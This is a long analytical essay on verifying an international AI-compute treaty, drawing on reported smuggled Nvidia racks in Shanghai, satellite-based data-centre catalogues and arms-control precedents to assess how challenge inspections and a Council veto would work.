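On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. The reporters learned of the chips from loan documents the companies had submitted to Chinese regulators (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

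One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The papers gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm that assembles Nvidia chips into servers, had built the rack. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, had listed a Blackwell server at the same site, as well as 32 servers with older H200 chips, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

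Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story. Gigabyte would not name the customer and did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It also said the shipments were licensed, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

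Loan papers are good evidence because the borrower wrote them for a lender, who needs to know which machine it can seize. An invented serial number would be very unlikely to match a real Gigabyte rack, but a dishonest borrower could have copied the number from a rack it did not own. In 2014, lenders at the Chinese port of Qingdao discovered a similar fraud, in which a trader had pledged the same metal several times. Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had shipped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Investigators could test this in Malaysia by asking the customer to produce the rack and reading the identifiers stored in its chips, because the loan papers would be false if the rack were there.

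The finding is strong evidence that at least one banned rack reached the site. It doesn't show who sent the rack, whether it is running or how many others there are. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026), and Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed ordinary commercial cooperation. But Kezhan's lender was a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, so if China's register left such chips out, Beijing would find it harder to say that no official knew about them.

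Even one rack would matter under the draft treaty. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that each of these chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The rack is therefore equivalent to about 180 H100s, or 11 times the size at which a state must register a cluster. The rack could reach the treaty's training limit in about nine weeks.

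Two days before Bloomberg's report, Reuters described a larger but vaguer set of records from the same data centre. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) says the records came from a central-bank registry of equipment that secures loans and leases. Companies linked to Huang listed up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million. Reuters said the records did not establish that any of these contained banned chips.

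The records do contain hints. One entry describes 1,024 chips with a computing power of "989 PFLOPs", which is close to the 1,013 or so that 1,024 H100s would provide at the precision Nvidia usually quotes. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, does the same arithmetic just as fast, so the figure fits either chip. A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 network cards of a kind that server makers often install one per chip. That suggests around 10,000 chips, although some cards could be spares or belong to other machines. An analyst can use hints like these to decide where to look next. A serial number is much more useful for a challenge, because it identifies one machine that the accused state must either produce or explain.

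### How Epoch AI builds its catalogue

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which starts from buildings, has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced 13 sites in November 2025, all in the United States, and the catalogue now has 96. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, so the 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July is out of date. The estimate has a wide 90 per cent confidence interval, from 30 to 79 per cent, because nobody knows the world total exactly.

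Epoch AI's staff find sites by following up news reports and databases, and sometimes by accident. While searching an Ohio business park for a Meta data centre, they came across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys pictures from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or pays for a satellite to take new ones. It needs a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit.

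Analysts can also use permits to learn what the pictures don't show. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and power. Since companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, analysts can use these figures to roughly estimate its electricity use. The application may also name the owner and include blueprints.

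Epoch AI then estimates the power available to the computers from the cooling equipment:

computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Estimates are usually less close than this, and Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computer power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. It compares several methods where it can. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

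Publishing the method lets readers find errors. Epoch AI reports that it first calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of that size. Its analysts had applied their model of cooling towers to a different kind of cooler. A government agency might make the same mistake in a secret assessment, which far fewer people could check.

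The study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how well the method works in China. Cottier and Bye bought images of three groups of nearly identical buildings. One group had few cooling towers and so probably held no powerful AI chips. The other two included four buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough to cool 286 megawatts of computers. Some of the buildings appeared to be running, because the images showed water vapour above one tower and coloured smears where fans had moved between exposures.

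Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were in each building from estimates of what Huawei was selling when the building opened. They estimated 81,000 working H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, and published the spreadsheet. The range is narrow enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than the biggest American sites, but too wide to check a register closely. If China declared 60,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger and had 100,000, both numbers would fall within the range. The catalogue is better at revealing a large site that a register omits than chips missing from a site the register lists.

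Satellite images can also reveal errors in company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies at both. A state that compiled its register from company announcements could therefore include sites that were not yet running.

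### Why America is easier to check than China

When Epoch AI's catalogue had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources and warns that the low count does not show where companies are building. There are certainly many more Chinese sites. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counted over 250 Chinese AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024.

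SemiAnalysis, a commercial firm, has gone further. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) say in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the firm tracks more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds in China, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts, and that other published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. But only paying customers can see the data for each building, so most readers have to trust the total.

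Two analysts writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, separately estimated China's AI computing at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One worked from chip supply and the other from demand, and they exchanged numbers only afterwards. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that both estimates could still be wrong in ways that happen to match. If the estimates are right, Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, has only about 3 per cent of the total.

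Outsiders could check an American declaration much more easily than a Chinese one. American counties put building permits online, local newspapers write about new data centres, and Epoch AI has already listed most of the biggest. If the United States left a gigawatt site off its register, Chinese diplomats could cite an American research group without revealing anything about their own spies. The United States would seldom be able to use public sources this way to challenge a Chinese declaration.

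### Natanz and the question of who supplied the lead

Open-source analysts were checking governments' weapons before they began counting chips. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building two nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. David Albright's institute then bought satellite images, which showed workers burying very large halls. In December the institute said Natanz was probably meant for enriching uranium with centrifuges. IAEA officials saw centrifuges there in February 2003.

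The exiles said they had their own sources inside Iran. Several journalists and former officials have suggested that Israeli intelligence gave them the information, and American agencies already knew about the site. The exiles' source has never been settled, but for Natanz it made little difference, because satellite images and then inspectors confirmed the important part of their claim.

It would matter more for a claim nobody could check. In 2015 the same group announced that it had found a secret enrichment site under a Tehran suburb and showed a photograph of a heavy door. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, and his colleagues found the picture on the website of an Iranian company that sold such doors. They identified the supposed site as the offices of a firm that made identity cards. A government that wants to plant a story can choose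 a messenger with one famous success, so an analyst should check each new tip independently, whatever the source's record.

Natanz also shows that an unlisted building may be legal. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran's breaches instead involved undeclared work with uranium. Similarly, an analyst who photographs an unlisted data centre under construction may not have found an omission, because a building without chips need not be in a register of chips.

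### Chinese missiles, counted well and badly

In June 2021 Lewis and Decker Eveleth reported that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. They knew from pictures of a training area that Chinese builders covered unfinished silos with inflatable domes, and they recognised the same domes, spaced about 3 kilometres apart, in commercial images of Yumen. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field in Xinjiang. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were wind farms.

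US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, replied publicly that people were discovering what it had been saying all along. It had warned of a Chinese build-up, but the outsiders published the coordinates, so anyone could look for themselves. The work didn't require seniority, as two years later the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *How Open-Source Intelligence Can Unlock Nuclear Secrets* (2023) still listed Eveleth as a graduate research assistant.

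The images could not show how many silos held missiles, and China could have meant to leave some empty to confuse an attacker. Analysts who estimated warhead numbers from silo counts had to guess how many silos were filled, much as Cottier and Bye had to infer the chips at Horinger.

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official, had made a much worse estimate in 2011. He and his students at Georgetown University spent three years collecting Chinese articles, blogs, television programmes and satellite images about the tunnels where China's army keeps its missiles. The tunnels were real, and Chinese state media had boasted of them. But the study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred.

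Critics, including Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the high figure to unsourced internet posts from the 1990s. Later writers had repeated it until it seemed to have several sources. The figure was also hard to reconcile with China's supply of plutonium, which outside specialists put at roughly 2 tonnes. At 4 kilograms a warhead, that would be enough for 500 warheads, while 3,000 would need 12 tonnes. In 2012 the head of Strategic Command said he believed China had several hundred warheads. China has since expanded its arsenal considerably, but the disputed estimate was of what it had in 2011.

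Critics could follow the Georgetown study's sources and find the weak one. They would probably have taken longer to discredit the same figure in a leaked intelligence summary. The study's mistake could easily recur with chips. The size of China's tunnels limits how many warheads they could hold, and a data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run, but neither shows how many are there.

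### The scientists and the yellow rain

In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins against people in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had described yellow droplets falling from aircraft, followed by sickness and death. A laboratory had also found the toxins in a few samples held by American officials. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

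Several scientists outside government doubted it, most prominently Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. They learned that the yellow spots were full of pollen from many kinds of plant, and that the grains had lost their protein, as they would in an insect's gut. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, recognised the spots as bee droppings. In 1984 Meselson, Seeley and a colleague went to Thailand, where wild honeybees flying overhead covered them with yellow spots. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists had also identified a similar shower in Jiangsu province as bee droppings.

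The bees accounted for the spots but not for the toxins or the refugees' stories. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the early toxin findings, and officials who re-interviewed witnesses found many of the accounts unreliable. Most scientists who have studied the case now think the accusation was mistaken. The United States has never withdrawn it, and a few specialists still defend it, partly because no inspectors could reach the sites of the alleged attacks in time.

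Meselson's group found the flaw without secret information, but it needed actual spots to examine and took several years. Chips leave no such trace, so outsiders who doubted an accusation about chips would need the accuser to release something they could test, such as a serial number or a dated image.

### Does independent confirmation change minds?

There is little direct evidence that the public trusts independent analysts more than governments, though people often assume it. In *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos tested part of this idea with survey experiments on Americans. They found that commercial satellite images from outside government could change people's views, and could strengthen or undercut an official claim depending on what the images showed. That supports using such images as a check. But an accusation about undeclared chips would have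 to persuade foreign diplomats, who might be under pressure from both sides, rather than ordinary Americans.

Gigabyte's shares fell by nearly 6 per cent on the first morning of trading after Bloomberg's report, while the Taiwanese market rose by 2.5 per cent. Investors evidently took the report seriously, although some may have doubted it and sold because they feared an investigation. The IAEA used the pictures from Albright's institute to ask for access to Lavisan-Shian, the demolished site in Tehran. In both cases people could act on the evidence without deciding whether they trusted its publisher.

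Confirmation seems to persuade people much less when they have a strong interest in the answer. The American government did not withdraw the yellow rain accusation after microscopy showed pollen in the samples, and claims that missile silos were wind farms continued after satellite images showed the silos. A verifying body should probably expect open evidence to influence mainly the undecided.

### Money, nationality and borrowed evidence

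Analysts who don't work for a government usually still have a stake in what they find. Culper Research, which published an investigation of Nvidia's business in China in May 2026, is a short seller. It bets that a company's shares will fall, so it can profit if readers believe a damaging report. It also has reason to look where others don't. Scribner notes that a Megaspeed employee told Culper that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss" after her formal resignation, and employees later told the Wall Street Journal much the same. Readers can check the filings in such a report, but should treat an anonymous quotation in it more cautiously than one from a newspaper with no financial stake in the share price.

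Research groups have funders and customers too. Epoch AI sells custom research alongside its free catalogue. In early 2025 it apologised for not being more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Although that case didn't involve data centres, a Chinese official could reasonably ask who had paid for a report on Huawei's data centres.

Most groups that study Chinese data centres in English are American, and a Chinese reader may see little difference between an American think tank and the American government. Publishing every step of an analysis partly addresses this, because a specialist in Beijing can then check it, for example by counting the same cooling fans at Horinger. Confirmation from a country outside the dispute would be more convincing, as the analysis by Norway's NORSAR was in the argument over China's alleged nuclear test.

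Open-source analysts may also rely on governments more than they seem to. Epoch AI estimates how many chips smugglers have brought into China, and its evidence on diversion comes mainly from indictments and journalism. American prosecutors wrote those indictments, and some of the journalism relies on American officials. If the United States cited the estimate to support an accusation, it could be repeating its own evidence. This problem affects Bloomberg's serial number less than most findings, because a Chinese borrower supplied the number and a Taiwanese manufacturer confirmed it. Analysts can help by stating whether each fact came from a government.

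### Closing the sources

An open source can disappear once someone uses it. Companies that have read about the Shanghai rack can leave serial numbers out of their next loan filings, if their lenders agree, and operators of warranty databases can start requiring a password. Beijing could also restrict the central bank's registry, but that would make it harder for lenders to check whether a borrower has already pledged the same equipment to someone else.

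China has closed other sources before. In 2023 its main database of academic papers cut off many foreign universities from parts of its collection, and some foreign users lost access to company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing acted partly because American think tanks had used such material to write about China's technology and armed forces. That spring, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies, and detained five Chinese employees. So open-source work can put people in danger even though it doesn't use secret agents.

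Epoch AI once protected its sources much as an intelligence agency would. In *GPU clusters*, an older dataset that it no longer maintains, Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese clusters and the links to the evidence, and rounded their figures to one significant digit. It kept the full records private "to protect the data sources". This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented outsiders from checking the Chinese entries. The current catalogue names Horinger and other Chinese sites.

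Governments can limit satellite images too. US law lets the government restrict what American satellite companies collect or sell during a crisis. The government has often used quieter methods, such as buying exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan in 2001. A separate law long kept American companies from selling detailed images of Israel. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through a US government account.

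An analyst can turn to a European or Chinese supplier for images, but a limit on image resolution alone would greatly reduce what the analyst could learn. With only the free Sentinel-2 images, Epoch AI could still see builders clearing the ground at Horinger but could not count the cooling units, and so could not estimate how many chips the site might hold. The parties to a chip agreement could promise not to restrict images of one another's data centres, and to keep building permits and registries of pledged equipment open to foreign readers. The United States already publishes most of this, so China would be giving up more and would probably ask for something in return.

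## From suspicion to inspection

A serial number in a loan filing or a row of cooling fans in a satellite image can make a hidden cluster seem very likely, but someone usually still has to enter the building and count the chips. Whether anyone can depends on the rules for requesting a visit, especially on who can block one.

### Article X, step by step

Under Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if it has "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Such activities appear to include keeping an undeclared cluster. The Executive Council considers the evidence and can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time other parties may watch the building, and their officials may search people and vehicles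 leaving it.

The state requesting an inspection and the state receiving it must both approve the inspectors. An accused state could delay the inspection by rejecting every name, so the Coalition Technical Body keeps lists of inspectors approved in advance. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory unless the Council changes the limit.

The accused government may get much more than 24 hours' warning, because Article XI lets a worried government ask it for an explanation first and allows five days for a reply. Nobody may search vehicles until the Council has called for an inspection. By the draft's figures, 2,000 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about six days, so the owner could start a banned training run when the question arrived and finish it about when the inspectors arrived.

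The limit of 20 visits a year also affects which sites a government would choose. Suppose an agency has a list of 100 suspected sites in one country, each with a 20 per cent chance of holding a cluster. Twenty visits in a year would find about four of the 20 or so clusters. The agency would save its requests for the strongest leads, even if weaker ones passed the threshold worked out earlier for seeking access. The accused country could also exploit the limit by putting chillers on a few empty sheds to waste inspectors' visits.

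### The consensus problem

The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. The draft makes no exception for an accused member, so either country could block any inspection on its own territory, while a country without a seat, such as Brazil, could not. The rule therefore protects the two countries that other governments would most want to check. The Council also needs consensus to find a violation or call for sanctions, so an accused member could block those too.

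Scher and colleagues give reasons for a small, powerful Council. No agreement would work without both countries, it has to accommodate their strategic interests, and two governments can change the rules faster than 40 can. These are good reasons for giving the two governments a large role, but they don't explain why an accused member should vote on an inspection of its own territory, and the notes on Article X don't discuss that vote. Perhaps neither government would sign a treaty that let its rival into military data centres at will. Under the draft, each is also expected to rely heavily on its own intelligence, which would make the Council's inspections less important.

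The veto looks stranger alongside Article XII, which lets a party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence sabotage or bomb the chips, as a last resort, without the Council's prior approval. The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre but not to destroy it. The threat of attack gives China a reason, in theory, to let inspectors in, but attacking a nuclear-armed country would be so dangerous that the threat might not persuade anyone.

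Taking away the accused member's vote is the simplest fix, but with only two members the accuser would decide alone, and China would suspect the United States of using inspections to spy. Adding five more countries to the Council and having the accuser and the accused abstain would give the decision to governments with less at stake, but more people would see the evidence and the decision would probably take longer.

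A third option is a quota, under which each government could inspect, say, six sites a year in the other's territory without asking the Council. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, though only at declared bases. A quota seems the most promising fix, because each side would know in advance the maximum number of inspections it could face. An inspecting government also wouldn't need to give its reasons, so it could act on a technician's report without revealing that it had a source. Each requesting government would need its own quota, because a friend of the accused could use up a shared one on empty buildings.

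Under any of these rules, officials should be able to watch the exits from the moment somebody files a request.

### Why nobody has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they did not copy its voting rule. Under the convention, a member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspection unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The two states involved can't vote. If the AI treaty's two-member Council adopted this rule, nobody would be left to vote on an American request to inspect a Chinese site, so the inspection would always go ahead.

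The inspected state can still protect its secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and may then wait up to 108 hours before letting them into the site. Five days is far too long for chips, though it may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where traces of a nerve agent can survive cleaning.

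No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and seem to clear the accused. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection. The accuser must also include the information behind its concern in the request, which may expose a source. A government that requests an inspection also invites one in return. The United States prepared for that in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

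Members also have gentler options. They can ask the OPCW's Council to clarify a doubtful situation and, if they are still worried after 60 days, request a special session of all members, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

A request against Syria would have been the easiest to justify. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. That would have been less dangerous, but it might not have added much, because a special arrangement from 2013 already let inspectors ask to visit sites in Syria that other members had named.

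The longer states leave the procedure unused, the more dramatic the first request will seem. A quota of visits would help an AI agreement avoid this if both sides used some of them in the first few months, before either had a serious accusation to make.

### Special inspections since 1993

The IAEA's special inspections have a similar history. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, counts only two attempts. In 1992 the Agency investigated plutonium experiments that Romania had not reported under its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The new government had asked for the inspection, which attracted little attention, and the Agency reported the results within four months. The other was the one North Korea refused in 1993.

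The Carnegie Endowment (2009) argues that the refusal made the Agency hesitant to request special inspections elsewhere, even where it had good reason to. In November 2010 the Agency's head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, called them "a normal tool" and said the Agency should use them more often, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010). The Agency has apparently not requested one since 1993. It has other ways to get into undeclared places, such as complementary access, and a state can agree to those without appearing to admit it is under suspicion.

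### Three cases in which inspectors got in

Inspectors have nevertheless settled some serious suspicions, usually because the government in charge wanted them to.

| Case | Claim | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1991–93 | It had declared all its nuclear material | Broad cooperation, including plant records | Consistent with the declaration |
| Kumchang-ri, 1999 | North Korea was hiding a nuclear site underground | Negotiated visit, followed by food aid | Empty tunnels |
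| Syria, from 2013 | It had declared its whole chemical weapons programme | Limited until the government fell in 2024, then broad | Undeclared bombs, rockets and sites |

South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and had secretly dismantled all seven devices by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons until March 1993. Inspectors at first calculated that the country's enrichment plant should have produced more uranium than was on the list. South Africa let them visit the places they asked to see and gave them the plant's old operating records. From these records, the IAEA concluded that the list was consistent with what the plant could have made, within the uncertainty of such measurements. South Africa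 had destroyed many papers about the weapons. If it had destroyed the plant's records too, it might, like Iraq, have been unable to prove that a true declaration was true.

American suspicions about Kumchang-ri began with a large amount of excavated soil. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security, reports that some analysts thought the site could hide a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and that nearby dams and a pipeline might be for cooling. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit but later accepted food aid, and after the visit it received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million.

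A team of 14 Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May 1999, according to the State Department statement in *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). They found almost all the tunnels were still bare rock. The government judged the site unsuitable for a plutonium reactor like the one at Yongbyon, according to FAS's summary of its report.

Reporters asked how the United States could be sure that North Korea had not fooled the team. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied that nobody could have pulled the wool over the team's eyes when "there wasn't any wool", according to the Acronym Institute's *Disarmament Diplomacy*. The United States had also secured the right to return, and a second team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). The analysts had been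 right that there was a large underground site. The visits showed that it held no reactor, but they did not show what North Korea had meant to put there.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and declared its weapons programme soon afterwards. Much of the declaration was correct. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But inspectors kept finding gaps, and by January 2022 Syria had amended the declaration 17 times, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022).

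An AI agreement should let states correct honest mistakes, but the Syrian case shows how a government could abuse this by admitting to each omission only after inspectors had found it. The verifying body should therefore give a state more credit for a correction made before anyone has asked about the missing chips.

The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors documents and access to sites and former weapons experts. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. That month they found dozens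 of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. In August, inspectors verified that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can't show inspectors everything. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the new authorities told the OPCW about them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate and partly blames Israeli air strikes, according to Flatoff (2026) in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. At the Security Council, Russia questioned how quickly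 the OPCW was assigning blame for the new finds.

South Africa let inspectors in after giving up its weapons, North Korea after negotiating something in return, and Syria after Assad lost power. None of them did so because an international body had overruled its objections. Inspectors found Syria's undeclared bombs and rockets more than 12 years after it joined the convention, and there may be more to find. A similar delay would be far too long for AI chips, since a hidden cluster could finish a banned training run within days or weeks.

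### What an empty hall means

In the earlier example of a tip about chips, finding nothing lowered the chance of guilt only from 50 to 44 per cent, because 80 per cent of guilty owners would have emptied the building first. If officials had searched every vehicle leaving the building since the request, and only 10 per cent of guilty owners could have got the chips out, finding nothing would lower the chance from 50 to 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that an empty hall is weak evidence of innocence unless inspectors know what left the building before they arrived.

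Inspectors can learn more from what the owner could not take away. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri were bare rock, so it was hard to believe that somebody had recently removed a reactor. A hall that had held 2,000 H100s would have needed over 2 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling. Suppose 90 per cent of emptied AI halls would still have the power and cooling equipment, while only 5 per cent of innocent warehouses would have anything similar. The table again assumes that 80 per cent of guilty owners would have removed the chips.

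| What inspectors find | Chance that the hall held the chips |
|---|---|
| No chips (they didn't check the equipment) | 44% |
| No chips, but heavy power and cooling equipment | 94% |
| No chips and no such equipment | 8% |

Inspectors should therefore record the transformers, pipes and electricity meters as carefully as the missing servers. They should also ask for the building's past electricity bills and compare them with the utility's records, in case the owner has altered the bills.

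This works less well if the owner says the building was an ordinary data centre, because the power and cooling would then have an innocent explanation. It hardly works at all for 100 chips, because the air conditioners they need are much like those on many commercial buildings.

An inspection that finds nothing may still do some good. An owner who moves 250 servers to avoid it has to stop any training run, find another building with enough power and set everything up again. If inspectors can return without warning, the owner can't safely bring the chips back. But the new building may be harder to find than the old one.

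### What a refusal should count for

Refusing an inspection is some evidence of guilt, but innocent states refuse too. A government may be protecting a real military secret, or may not want to set a precedent for its rival. North Korea made the United States negotiate for months over access to tunnels that turned out to be empty. British analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq, expecting that inspectors would either find something or be refused access, and neither happened.

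How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on the rules. Suppose a treaty obliges states to admit inspectors, and 60 per cent of guilty states would refuse anyway but only 20 per cent of innocent ones would. A refusal would then raise an even chance of guilt to 75 per cent. Under the draft AI treaty, a Council member could refuse legally by withholding its vote. If 90 per cent of guilty members and 70 per cent of innocent ones would withhold theirs, a refusal would raise the chance only to 56 per cent. The veto would therefore stop the inspection and make the refusal much weaker evidence of guilt.

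If a treaty obliges states to admit inspectors, the penalty for refusing should be heavy enough that a state hiding chips wouldn't accept it just to keep them.

The body should also consider what the state offers instead. A government with a secret but lawful computer system could let inspectors measure the building's power use, or cover the servers' screens and labels before inspectors count them. These checks would not always distinguish AI chips from other computers, but a low power reading could rule out a large cluster. A state that rejects even the power reading gives more reason for suspicion than one that refuses only to let inspectors see the machines.
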